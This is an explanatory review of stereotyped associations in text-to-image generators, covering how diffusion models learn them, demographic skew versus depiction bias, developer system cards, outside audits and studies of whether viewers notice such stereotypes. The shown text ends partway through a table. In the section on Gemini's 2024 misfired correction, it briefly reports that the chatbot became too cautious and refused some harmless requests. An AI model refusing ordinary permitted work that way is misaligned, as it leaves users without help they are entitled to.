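# Detecting subtle stereotypes in text-to-image generators

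## How image generators come to carry stereotyped associations

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written request, the prompt, into a new image. Stable Diffusion, whose components are public, and OpenAI's DALL·E brought the technology to a mass audience in 2022, and people now use generators to illustrate news stories, textbooks and advertisements. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week.

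Image generators learn from pictures that people have made and captioned, and they reproduce patterns in those pictures. One result is the stereotyped association, a regular link in a generator's output between a social group and a trait, role, object or setting not specified in the prompt. A single picture of a woman chef smiling at the camera is very weak evidence of such a link, because some chefs do smile at cameras, but hundreds of pictures in which the women smile and the men cook are much stronger evidence.

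### From static to picture

Developers start with pictures and captions from the web. The public collection LAION-400M originally contained 400 million such pairs, with captions taken from alt text, the short description a web page attaches to a picture. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to predict how to remove it, using the caption as a guide. After training on millions of pictures at every level of noise, from light grain to complete static, the network has learned which kinds of pictures go with which kinds of words. Engineers call this kind of generator a diffusion model.

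To make a new image, the generator begins with pure static. A number called the seed fixes that static, so the same seed always gives the same start. The network then removes noise in steps. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, examined four diffusion models that took between 20 and 50 steps each. At every step the network usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the software combines them:

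*v* = *v*(no prompt) + λ × [*v*(prompt) − *v*(no prompt)]

The number λ sets how strongly the prompt affects the image. When λ is above 1, the result goes past the network's prediction for the prompt, moving directly away from its prediction for no prompt. This makes images follow their prompts more closely, and presumably also strengthens anything else the network associates with the words.

An image generator sets the broad layout first and adds detail later. When Chakraborty and colleagues compared images of men and women in the same jobs, the difference in layout reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10 to 20% of the generation steps. The early steps therefore largely determine whether a chef bends over a counter or faces the viewer. Because the prompt and seed together determine the image, anyone who can set the seed can change one word of the prompt and see how that word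 affects the image.

OpenAI (2025) described the image generator inside GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model predicts each token, a small piece of the image, from the text and the tokens already in place. A writer at the newsletter Interconnects guessed that GPT-4o drafts the image this way, from top left to bottom right, and then passes the draft to a diffusion model for finishing. The finding about early steps comes from pure diffusion models and may not apply to GPT-4o. But both kinds of system must fill in details that a short prompt leaves out.

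### Filling in what the prompt leaves open

Given the prompt "a chef", an image generator must choose the chef's face, age and pose, as well as the setting, lighting and camera position. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) points out that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, and it sorts these omissions into kinds. Some facts are so ordinary that nobody states them, such as that people wear clothes. Some words, such as "toy", are too broad to draw. Prompts also often leave out local context, so one about a man counting money in a car does not mention the currency or which side the steering wheel is on. Other objects are only implied, like the knife in a scene where a monkey cuts a cake.

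When a prompt leaves a visible detail open, an image generator still has to draw something, and what it draws is its default. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) argue in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that these defaults follow the norms of the training data and the training process. In their plainest example, which involves no people, they asked Stable Diffusion for front doors, with and without the name of a continent. Of the doors generated without a continent in the prompt, 99% looked most like the North American ones.

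Training rewards the network for producing pictures that resemble the training photographs with similar captions. If most photographs with "chef" in the caption show men, the network will tend to depict a chef as a man. If web photographs of women chefs are also more often profile portraits, and those of men more often kitchen scenes, the prompt "woman chef" will tend to produce a portrait. This can happen even if no caption mentioned a pose, as long as the words and the pose appeared together often enough.

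In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly this pull affects who appears in generated images. They ran automatic detectors and classifiers over the whole collection and labelled nearly 200 million people by perceived gender and race or ethnicity. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. For each of thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they then calculated the share of women among the captioned pictures that showed only women or only men. They also had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate images of each category, aiming for 100 usable ones, and calculated the share of women in those.

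The two shares rose and fell together, and a straight line from the share in the data to the share in the output explained 63 to 64% of the variation between categories. That is a lot for a simple rule, but the data only approximately matched what the models had learned from, because the two generators had trained on parts of a larger sister collection, LAION-5B. Girrbach and colleagues attributed the rest of the variation to less direct effects of the data, such as links that pass from one word to another, and to amplification inside the model. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the category words occurred with people who were not white.

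These figures cover who gets drawn, not how people stand or what they hold. It is a reasonable inference, but only an inference, that posture and props pass from photographs to output in the same way. The collection does contain plenty of associations that a generator could learn. Only 17% of its pictures of people show both men and women, so a caption about a whole scene usually attaches to one gender. Girrbach and colleagues looked for themes in machine-written descriptions of the people and found that weapons and the military stood out for men perceived as Middle Eastern, and flowers and pregnancy for women perceived as white.

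### Who appears and how they appear

A demographic skew is an imbalance in who appears when the prompt doesn't specify identity. For example, a generator has a demographic skew if nearly all the people it produces are men when it is prompted for "a chef" a hundred times.

If a user asks a generator for a man working as a chef and, from the same seed, a woman working as a chef, it draws both, so counting the men and women can't reveal a bias. But in the chef pair that Chakraborty and colleagues show, only the man is working, while the woman poses. They call this depiction bias, a difference in how the generator shows people of different groups once it is settled who appears.

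They also give the idea a formal definition. Let φ stand for a list of visible facts that the request does not determine, such as pose, gaze, framing, expression, clothing and objects in the hand. For a given occupation, depiction bias is the average over seeds

β = average of [φ(woman) − φ(man)]

where each woman and man come from the same seed. If β is zero, the generator shows the two alike on average. Cues that mark gender itself, such as facial hair, stay out of φ, since drawing them is simply doing what the user asked. Where that boundary runs is partly a matter of judgement. Chakraborty and colleagues treat cosmetics as a mark of gender and jewellery as part of the depiction, and another auditor could reasonably move either one. The definition covers gender only, but nothing in it depends on gender, and the same subtraction works for any group a prompt can name. Bianchi and colleagues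 requested photographs of men with their cars, for instance, and the American got a shiny new one while the Ethiopian's was in bad repair.

Skew and depiction bias can occur separately. For example, a generator might return 50 men and 50 women for a hundred requests for "a chef", but show 40 of the men cooking and only 15 of the women. The numbers of men and women are equal, but the images still associate kitchen work with men.

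The imaginary case is also an example of a subtle error, in which nothing is wrong with any single image. The woman is plainly a chef, the kitchen is convincing, and she happens to be smiling at the camera. Crude errors are easier to detect, since a viewer can spot a caricature in one image and a missing group in a couple of dozen.

### Older roots

People posed women and men differently in pictures long before image generators existed. In *Gender Advertisements*, the sociologist Goffman (1976) sorted advertising photographs by small details of posture. Women's hands touch or caress objects rather than grasp or manipulate them. When one person instructs another, the male instructs the female, even when both are children. Goffman ended many of his series with a few pictures in which the sexes had changed places, so that the reader would suddenly see how odd the pose was. The chef pair works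 in much the same way. He argued that viewers do not find such pictures "peculiar and unnatural", not that the advertisements showed how people really behave.

A few years earlier, the critic John Berger had summed up a similar observation about European painting as "men act and women appear", which Chakraborty and colleagues use as their epigraph. According to *Photography, Advertising and Feminism through the Prism of Erving Goffman’s Gender Advertisements*, Goffman was partly rejecting Berger's approach, which held that advertising could create an illusory world. Goffman saw advertisements as exaggerated versions of everyday acts.

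*Face-ism and Objectification in Mainstream and LGBT Magazines* traces the idea of face-ism to the psychologists Archer, Iritani, Kimes and Barrios. In 1983 they measured pictures of men and women by dividing the length of the face by the length of the face and body together. Men had higher ratios in magazines from the United States and eleven other countries, and in artworks spanning 600 years. Later results are mixed. *Hidden Sexism* (2007) found no significant overall difference between men and women in 779 photographs from six American magazines, although men in intellectual occupations still had higher ratios than women in similar ones. The comparison of mainstream and LGBT magazines found face-ism in *Newsweek* but not in *Time*. A generator trained on images from the web therefore learns from a mixture of publications that show this pattern and publications that don't.

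### Crude bias in 2022, and the first corrections

Simple prompts were enough to reveal bias in the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the job. They classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in American labour statistics. All of the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants appeared as women, and the share of men among chefs was well above the real figure. The model also produced caricatures, such as brown faces with dark hair and beards for "a terrorist".

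CLIP, the component that connects text and pictures inside Stable Diffusion, classified the images automatically by comparing each one with averages built from photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. It had to assign every image to one of two genders and one of three races, even if none fit. The percentages are therefore less reliable than they seem, but classification errors seem unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points.

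OpenAI had filtered and rebalanced DALL·E's training data, and when Bianchi and colleagues prompted it with occupations, it returned people with a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. Other stereotyped associations remained. A prompt for a disabled woman leading a meeting produced a visibly disabled person who seemed to be listening to someone else in charge, which did not happen when "blonde" replaced "disabled". The house next to an African man was plainer and more worn-down than the one next to an American man. These examples were picked from the first page of results, so they show that the associations occurred, but not how often.

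Debiasing is any change that developers or users make to data, training, prompts or sampling in order to reduce bias in the output. The main kinds differ in where they intervene:

- **Data selection.** Developers filter or rebalance the pictures before training, for example by adding photographs of women at work in kitchens.
- **Fine-tuning.** Developers train a finished generator a little further, so that its weights shift toward a target such as an even mix of men and women among chefs.
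- **Prompt rewriting.** A service or a user adds words to the request, and "a chef" becomes "a woman chef" some of the time.
- **Steering during sampling.** Software changes the network's predictions while the image is forming and leaves the weights alone; one such method, Fair Diffusion, pushes the image along concepts that the user supplies.

Most of this work has focused on who appears in the images. Chakraborty and colleagues note that once the prompt names a gender, there is no gender balance left to correct. For example, when a service rewrites "a chef" as "a woman chef", the output includes one more woman, but the generator still draws her with whatever defaults it has for women chefs.

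## What debiasing has corrected and what it leaves

By their own counts, developers have made progress on demographic skew. In a system card, a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it ran before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives detailed figures comparing the image generator inside GPT-4o with the older DALL·E 3.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o

OpenAI used underspecified prompts that described either one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", or a group, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times, automatically labelled the people in the images by gender, race and skin tone, and summarised the labels in two ways.

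One measure is the share of prompts that gave more than one value in the 20 runs. If "a doctor" produces 19 men and one woman, the prompt counts as mixed for gender. The other is Shannon entropy, which describes how evenly people fall into the categories. OpenAI's scale runs from 0, when everyone is in one category, to 1, when all categories are equally common. The usual formula for such a scale is

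*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

where *k* is the number of categories and each *p* is the share of people in one of them. Ten men and ten women score 1, while 19 men and one woman score 0.29. For prompts that described one person, OpenAI reported these results:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts giving more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
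| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts giving more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts giving more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |
| Entropy for skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, and it improved much more on race and skin tone than on gender. The share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Group images were closer to gender balance, with women making up 44% of the people in them, up from 35%. Every group prompt produced both men and women across its 20 runs.

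The gender entropy of 0.27 is surprisingly low, since a split of 79 to 21 would have scored 0.74 if OpenAI had pooled all the single-person images. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. That fits the other measure, in which 54% of the prompts gave the same gender 20 times out of 20. A user who asks GPT-4o for a particular kind of person will therefore often get only men or only women, however many times they ask. An overall split can also mislead, because a generator that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman could have an even total.

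Both measures count who appears, so neither can detect depiction bias. OpenAI acknowledged that the outputs "still predominantly favor male subjects" and wrote that there was no single correct balance to aim for.

### A correction that misfired

Adding variety can make images less accurate. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in the uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers produced similar errors. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people at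 the end of August, at first for paying users.

The mistake in the images of German soldiers from 1943 was obvious from a single picture, because most people know roughly who served in that army. It shows that a demographic correction can do harm when it is applied without regard to the rest of the prompt, though subtler errors are rarely so easy to see.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for this kind of mistake with prompts that should give uniform results, such as "The founding fathers", and measured how often the people in the images had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. GPT-4o was also more varied on open prompts, which suggests that developers can improve both variety and historical accuracy.

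### What developers have published since

Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (August 2024) compares the demographics of people generated by Imagen 2 and Imagen 3. Google used classifiers to estimate the gender, age and skin tone of people in images made from generic prompts that called for people. From Imagen 2 to Imagen 3, the share of people who looked masculine fell from 67% to 63%, and the share of prompts that produced people of only one gender fell from 50% to 15%. The share of people with the two darkest skin tones on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), rose from 0.8% to 1.6%. Google states that Imagen 3 "improves or maintains results", although the share of people in the younger of the two age groups rose slightly, from 56% to 58%.

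Google's later documents on its Gemini image models contain much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers the model marketed as Nano Banana Pro, gives no figures on who appears in the images or how they are portrayed. It gives scores from human ratings of image quality, text rendering and editing, and lists the kinds of safety evaluation that Google carried out. The known limitations it lists include blurry small text and confusion between left and right.

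The same is true of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February card for Nano Banana 2, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), from June. Both cards mention an automatic test of diversity, but it concerns the style of "non-natural images". The February card refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* for further safety details, where the automated safety tests score written answers. Google DeepMind says on its product page for Nano Banana 2 that it also evaluates "representation", but it gives no results there.

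OpenAI's recent cards have the same gap. For its *System Card* (2026), published in April with ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that break its rules. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke them, and OpenAI's filters caught 658 of those. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reported that the two versions of the new model let through a forbidden image on 1.1% and 1.4% of such prompts, compared with 1.6% for Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant.

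The September card breaks these results down into categories such as sexual content, violence and hate. Neither card reports a test of demographic skew or depiction bias. An image of a woman chef posing with her arms folded breaks no rule, so a test for forbidden images wouldn't flag it, and neither would filters that judge one image at a time. Both companies may well run demographic tests they don't publish, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether the gains OpenAI reported in 2025 have lasted.

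### An outside audit of two commercial generators

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) is an external audit of two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. It used four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model ran each prompt 400 times at default settings, which gave 3,200 images. The software library DeepFace then estimated the gender, race and age of each person.

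Measuring skin tone needed more care, because warm light or heavy shadow can make the same skin look darker. Balestri first evened out the contrast, then estimated the colour of the light from the brightest part of the background and corrected the image for it. A mask removed the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, leaving only skin. The software sorted the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colour, averaged the largest groups, and matched the result to the nearest tone on the Monk scale and two others, including the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification with six types from palest to darkest.

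DeepFace classified 95.9% of the people from Gemini and 96.9% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as white. There was not a single Black person among Gemini's 1,600 images, and GPT Image 1.5 produced 38. The people were mostly young adults, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5. For gender, the two models had opposite defaults. Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time, and GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time, but the second figure varied enormously with the wording:

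| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tested only "someone" would have concluded that GPT Image 1.5 favours women. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an old bias towards men, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its web data. That is possible, but the images alone can't show why either model behaves as it does.

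The racial result looks much worse than the 67% white that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, but the model, the prompts and the classifier were all different, so the gap isn't evidence of a decline. The new figure does show how lenient one of OpenAI's measures is. If a generator draws white people 96.9% of the time, about 47% of 20-image sets will still include someone of another race, and the measure would count every such set as mixed.

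About 92% of the people GPT Image 1.5 generated fell into the two palest Fitzpatrick skin types, compared with 55% of those from Gemini. For "a person", Gemini's average on the Monk skin tone scale was 5.1, near the middle, even though DeepFace labelled nearly all of Gemini's people white. Balestri did not report checking DeepFace's labels against human judgement, so the racial percentages may be too extreme.

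Make-up may account for some of the apparent range of skin tones in Gemini's images, since almost all the people in them were women. Balestri noticed, but did not measure, that the women often wore blush and other warm colours on their cheeks, which the mask did not remove. Men wore less and often appeared in flatter or cooler light. Differences in how a generator depicts women and men can therefore affect demographic figures that are meant to measure only who appears.

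### Eight open models and three corrections

Four nearly empty prompts reveal a generator's defaults but little about its stereotypes of jobs or personalities. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested for those stereotypes with 47,040 prompts about 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation and 12 pairs of opposite traits. It tested eight models with publicly downloadable weights, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Cascade. All are several years old, and none is a current commercial service.

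Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. Implicit bias appears when the prompt leaves identity open, as when "a nurse" always produces a woman. Explicit bias appears when the prompt names an identity that goes against a stereotype, such as "a male nurse", and the generator fails to follow it. Explicit bias differs from depiction bias, although both arise after the prompt has named a group. A generator passes the test for explicit bias if it draws a man, whatever he is doing or wearing.

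Luo and colleagues labelled the images with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. After the model was further trained on photographs of faces, its answers about sex, race and age matched the labels ten trained people gave to 1,000 generated images 97.9% of the time on average. To measure implicit bias, Luo and colleagues compared the mix of people in the images with American labour statistics or world population figures, and converted the similarity into a score out of 100. The eight image generators scored between 82 and 89. These scores are less impressive than they sound because the lowest the formula can give is 50, since shares of people can't be negative.

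Most of the models were fairly balanced by sex but not by race, and newer models weren't always more varied. For the prompt "an attractive person", 79% of the people from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were white, compared with between 92% and 100% for four later models. In all five, at least 99% were young. Three compressed versions of the model SDXL, which run faster, all scored lower than the original.

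On explicit bias, the models followed requests for a particular sex better than requests for a particular age, and they struggled with prompts about two people. For example, they drew a white husband with an East Asian wife but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife. The general difficulty may come from a scarcity of training pictures with several people, but that doesn't so easily explain why one couple was harder than the other.

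Luo and colleagues also checked whether the skew changed with the meaning of the prompt. They call it ignorance when a generator draws too many white people for both "rich" and "poor", and discrimination when it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". On their scale, 0 is pure ignorance, 1 is pure discrimination and 0.5 is neither. All eight models scored between 0.62 and 0.66. The skew is therefore a stereotyped association, and adding the same number of Black people to every kind of image would not remove it.

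Luo and colleagues then tried three debiasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had an implicit bias score of 86.6, where higher means less biased. Fair Diffusion raised the score to 89.2, a fine-tuning method to 92.3, and PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts, to 93.4. They describe the methods' efficacy as limited, but the gains look small partly because of the scale, and PreciseDebias closed about half the gap to a perfect score. The methods also lowered the discrimination figure from 0.64 to between 0.56 and 0.58. Each method still left a clear part of the bias in place, and the tests covered only implicit bias in an old model.

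Rewriting prompts to balance one attribute can also unintentionally shift another. When Luo and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo for a tennis player, 51% of the players were women. With "white" in the prompt, the share was 56%, with "Black" 40%, with "East Asian" 35% and with "South Asian" 22%. A service that added these four descriptions equally often would even out race but cut the share of women to about 38%.

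### How far the premise holds

Current generators remain substantially biased. GPT-4o showed many more Black people than DALL·E 3, and the groups it drew were split almost evenly by gender. But more than half of OpenAI's prompts for one person still produced only one gender, and a later OpenAI model drew almost only white people when the prompt was nearly empty. These results are also becoming dated. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list a Nano Banana 2.1 from October 2026, several releases after the Gemini model that Balestri tested, and its defaults may be quite different.

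Hardly any evidence supports or contradicts the premise for depiction bias. OpenAI, Google, and Luo and colleagues all counted categories of people, and none of their published statistics cover pose, gaze, clothing or handheld objects. Balestri's remark about make-up is the only observation of that kind, and Balestri made it after looking through the images when the measurements had produced an odd result.

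## What viewers notice, and what unnoticed stereotypes do to them

Unlike Balestri, ordinary users have no odd measurement to make them look more closely. They type a request, glance at a few pictures and choose one. They could miss a subtle stereotype because a few pictures cannot show a pattern that exists only across many. People may also fail to question a picture that looks the way they expected, and several small studies support this. They may look less closely at a polished picture because it has no obvious flaws, but there is very little evidence for that.

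### A pattern that no single picture contains

Suppose an image generator shows men working in 60% of its pictures of male chefs, and women working in 40% of its pictures of female chefs. In the other pictures the chef simply poses. A user asks for one man and one woman. If the two pictures are independent, the possible results are:

| | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The man works and the woman poses | 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |
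| The woman works and the man poses | 0.4 × 0.4 | 16% |
| Both work or both pose | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 48% |

Nearly two thirds of users would therefore see either no difference or the reverse of the stereotype. Even the 36% who see the stereotype learn very little from it. A fair generator that showed men and women each working half the time would produce the same pair 25% of the time, so the biased generator is only 1.44 times as likely to produce it. An auditor needs far more than one pair to tell a biased generator from a fair one.

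Pictures made from the same seed tend to resemble each other, which makes the bias even harder to see in a single pair. In the extreme case, the woman is shown working only in pairs where the man is too, so 20% of pairs show the stereotype, none show the reverse, and 80% show no difference.

Cues that are unremarkable individually can also form a stereotype when nearly every image repeats them. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that the generator Stable Diffusion XL depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes.

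### Seeing many pictures is not enough

Most people don't spot a stereotype even when they see enough pictures together to reveal it. In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) showed grids of nine pictures from Google's image search to crowdworkers in Britain, the United States and India. The participants first wrote down the keywords they thought best described each grid, without knowing where the pictures came from. The researchers later revealed the search terms and asked how objective the results were, on a scale from 1 to 7. This order kept people from guessing early that the experiment was about bias.

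Otterbacher and colleagues counted any rating from 1 to 4 as "not objective". Of 280 participants, 28 gave such a rating to the pictures for "hot air balloon", a neutral comparison. The count was 70 for "smart person" (mostly men), 92 for "warm person" (mostly women), 59 for "aggressive person" (mostly men) and 60 for "anxious person" (mostly women). So only a third of participants objected even to the "warm person" pictures. These numbers probably undercount the people who saw the imbalance, since someone can notice that nearly all the "warm" people are women and still think the search engine is working properly.

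Researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University ran a test that comes closer to depiction bias, though it used an emotion classifier, which labels facial expressions, rather than an image generator. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes how Chen, Sundar and Jang created and tested 12 versions of a prototype in three experiments with a total of 769 people. They showed participants examples of the faces used to train the system and asked whether it treated every racial group equally.

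In the first experiment, both groups appeared, but the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, one group was missing or scarce. For example, both categories might show only white faces. The third experiment used these versions, their opposites and one balanced version, and had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

In all three experiments, most participants reported no bias. They generally suspected it only when they saw the classifier make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's well. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) concludes in its abstract that people judge such a system by its performance rather than its training pictures. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

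Penn State gives no percentages beyond "most". To answer the question, participants had to notice that race and emotion went together and then work out that a system trained on such pictures would treat people unequally. Some may have managed only the first step. People looking at a generator's output need only that step, so the experiments may overstate how much those viewers miss.

Viewers of generated images are worse off in another respect, because a stereotyped image may not contain the kind of plain mistake that alerted people to a classifier's stereotypes. Labeling a smiling man as sad is clearly wrong, but a generator that draws a woman chef posing has still done what the user asked.

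### Pictures that look as expected

Otterbacher and colleagues also measured sexism with a standard 22-item questionnaire. It separates hostile sexism, which involves negative stereotypes of women, from benevolent sexism, a positive but traditional view of them. People who scored higher on benevolent sexism were less likely to say that the "smart person" and "warm person" pictures were not objective, even after the analysis controlled for country, age, gender and experience. Hostile sexism made no clear difference, and neither kind predicted the ratings for "aggressive" or "anxious".

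At the start of the experiment, participants guessed the keyword from the pictures alone. Those who correctly guessed "smart person" or "warm person" had higher average scores on both kinds of sexism than those who guessed wrong. Presumably a grid of men looked more like smart people to them. The correlations were weak, as Otterbacher and colleagues acknowledge, but they fit the idea that viewers don't question a picture that matches what they already believe.

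An earlier study of Google's image search by Kay and colleagues found something similar. According to *Perceptions in Pixels*, people judged pictures that matched gender stereotypes, such as a male doctor, to be more "professional" and "appropriate".

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked at expectations more directly by interviewing 17 people in the United States for an hour each. Before showing any pictures, they asked participants to describe or sketch what they would expect from a request such as "a photo of a French person". The participants then saw what DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core had produced, and learned only at the end that the pictures were AI-generated.

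Barve and colleagues report that participants paid close attention to background, pose, expression and clothing but rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity among their expectations. One expected a picture of a French person to show narrow streets, balconies and perhaps the Eiffel Tower in the background. Another, asked about a manager, began, "I imagine him at a computer or in a meeting". A third described a scientist as "he", with a white coat, huge glasses and a look of concentration. Participants often found stereotyped pictures closer to what they had in mind, and they tended to treat the cues they noticed as signs that the picture was right.

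To measure how stereotyped the pictures were, Barve and colleagues devised a Social Stereotype Index:

SSI = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

Each *x* is the answer to one question about a set of pictures, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The nine questions for occupations asked whether the pictures reinforced a negative stereotype about gender, race, age, clothing, gestures, props and so on. A set with three yes answers out of nine scores 0.33. GPT-4o answered the questions for 100 prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives such as "rude".

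The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for all three kinds of prompt. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes, the averages fell to between 0.11 and 0.18. Two of the researchers checked 90 sets by hand and agreed with 88% of GPT-4o's answers. But the index depends heavily on what GPT-4o labels a negative stereotype. It also scores each set of pictures separately, so it doesn't measure differences in how men and women appear in the same job.

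Seeing an alternative can change what a viewer expects. One participant felt that the original pictures of "a beautiful person", with light skin and Western features, matched the request. After seeing the more varied set, the same participant called it better and pointed out its range of clothes, ethnicities and genders. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that viewers question a default more readily when they can compare it with something else.

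Some evidence points the other way. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan asked 133 crowdworkers to choose 20 out of 50 pictures of "a person" from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and rank them by how well they matched their expectations. Software measured how closely each picture resembled the other 49. The two pictures that people most often placed near the top ranked only 40th and 38th for resemblance to the rest. For a prompt this open, at least, the generator's typical picture wasn't what people had in mind. But the software measured overall visual similarity, so the result doesn't show that people rejected the stereotyped pictures in particular.

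### Does polish hide bias?

Early image generators gave people extra fingers and melted faces, and viewers who noticed these errors might have gone on to question the rest of the picture. Clean, convincing images don't give viewers that reason to look closer. Barve and colleagues assume that users are less aware of bias when pictures look photorealistic, but they didn't test this.

Participants in the study by Barve and colleagues found some of DALL·E's pictures "synthetic" or like caricatures, while they often described those from Midjourney and Stability AI as photorealistic. Because the three generators had similar scores on the stereotype index, finding that viewers spotted more stereotypes in DALL·E's pictures would have given rough support to the idea that polish makes stereotypes harder to notice. The researchers reported no such comparison. A proper experiment would show the same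 stereotyped pattern at two levels of image quality and count how many people noticed it. Neither the image-search study nor the Penn State experiments varied quality in this way, so the effect of polish remains an inference.

An episode from the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues gives this idea a little support. Stable Diffusion's safety filter had replaced some pictures with black squares because it classified them as too sexual. Three women, from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela, noticed the squares immediately and asked about them before starting their task. They were angry to learn the reason, and all three commented on how sexualised the remaining pictures were. The conversation started with a visible fault, but the researchers' explanation also told the women what to look for, and a black square is a very different fault from a badly drawn hand.

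### People who do notice

Those three women took part in the study that provides the strongest evidence that viewers can notice stereotypes. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users about pictures of people who shared their nationality or gender. Each participant saw 50 pictures for each of two prompts, such as "Person from Canada" and "Man from Canada", ranked 20 of them, and discussed whether they felt represented.

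Many participants saw patterns quickly. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set of pictures, only "tall white guys with beards". A woman from China noticed people wearing face masks, which she put down to Covid. A woman from Venezuela remarked that the faces all had the same nose, a pattern visible only when comparing pictures. A nonbinary participant from Britain described the nonbinary people in the pictures as "women-lite", and the researchers also measured these pictures as more similar to the ones of women than to the ones of men.

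Some viewers who noticed a pattern thought it was reasonable. A man from an Indian city saw that most of the pictures showed rural life and said this made sense for a mostly rural country, but he still expected one or two pictures out of 50 to look more like his own life.

Together with the result for Black participants at Penn State, the interviews suggest that people notice much more when a picture misrepresents their own group, because they know from experience what is missing. But Ghosh and colleagues showed participants large sets of pictures and asked directly about representation, so the interviews don't show how often the same people would notice a stereotype in four pictures while making a slide for work. The stereotypes were also fairly crude and came from an old model. An auditor could usefully do the same, showing large sets of pictures to members of the groups depicted.

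### Does exposure change viewers?

A stereotype that nobody notices might still affect what people believe. Sim, Brigham and colleagues tested this in three studies with 1,881 American participants, reported in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*. They told participants that the task was to try out a new image generator. Participants picked prompts from a menu, saw four pictures for each, and counted how many looked like real photographs. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL and showed faces of people in 12 occupations. Six of these, such as nurse and librarian, are usually associated with women, and six, such as physicist and engineer, with men.

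The researchers controlled how many women and men each participant saw:

- In the strongly stereotyped version, all four pictures for an occupation showed the expected gender.
- In the mildly stereotyped version, three did.
- The balanced version had two women and two men.
- In the counter-stereotyped version, all four showed the opposite gender, so every physicist was a woman and every nurse a man.
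- Another group saw only objects and animals, such as books and a bird.
- In the second study, one group skipped the pictures altogether.

Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. Someone who associates brilliance with men should sort faster when words such as "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do. A score of 0 means no difference in speed, and a higher score means a stronger association between men and brilliance.

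| Average score after seeing | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
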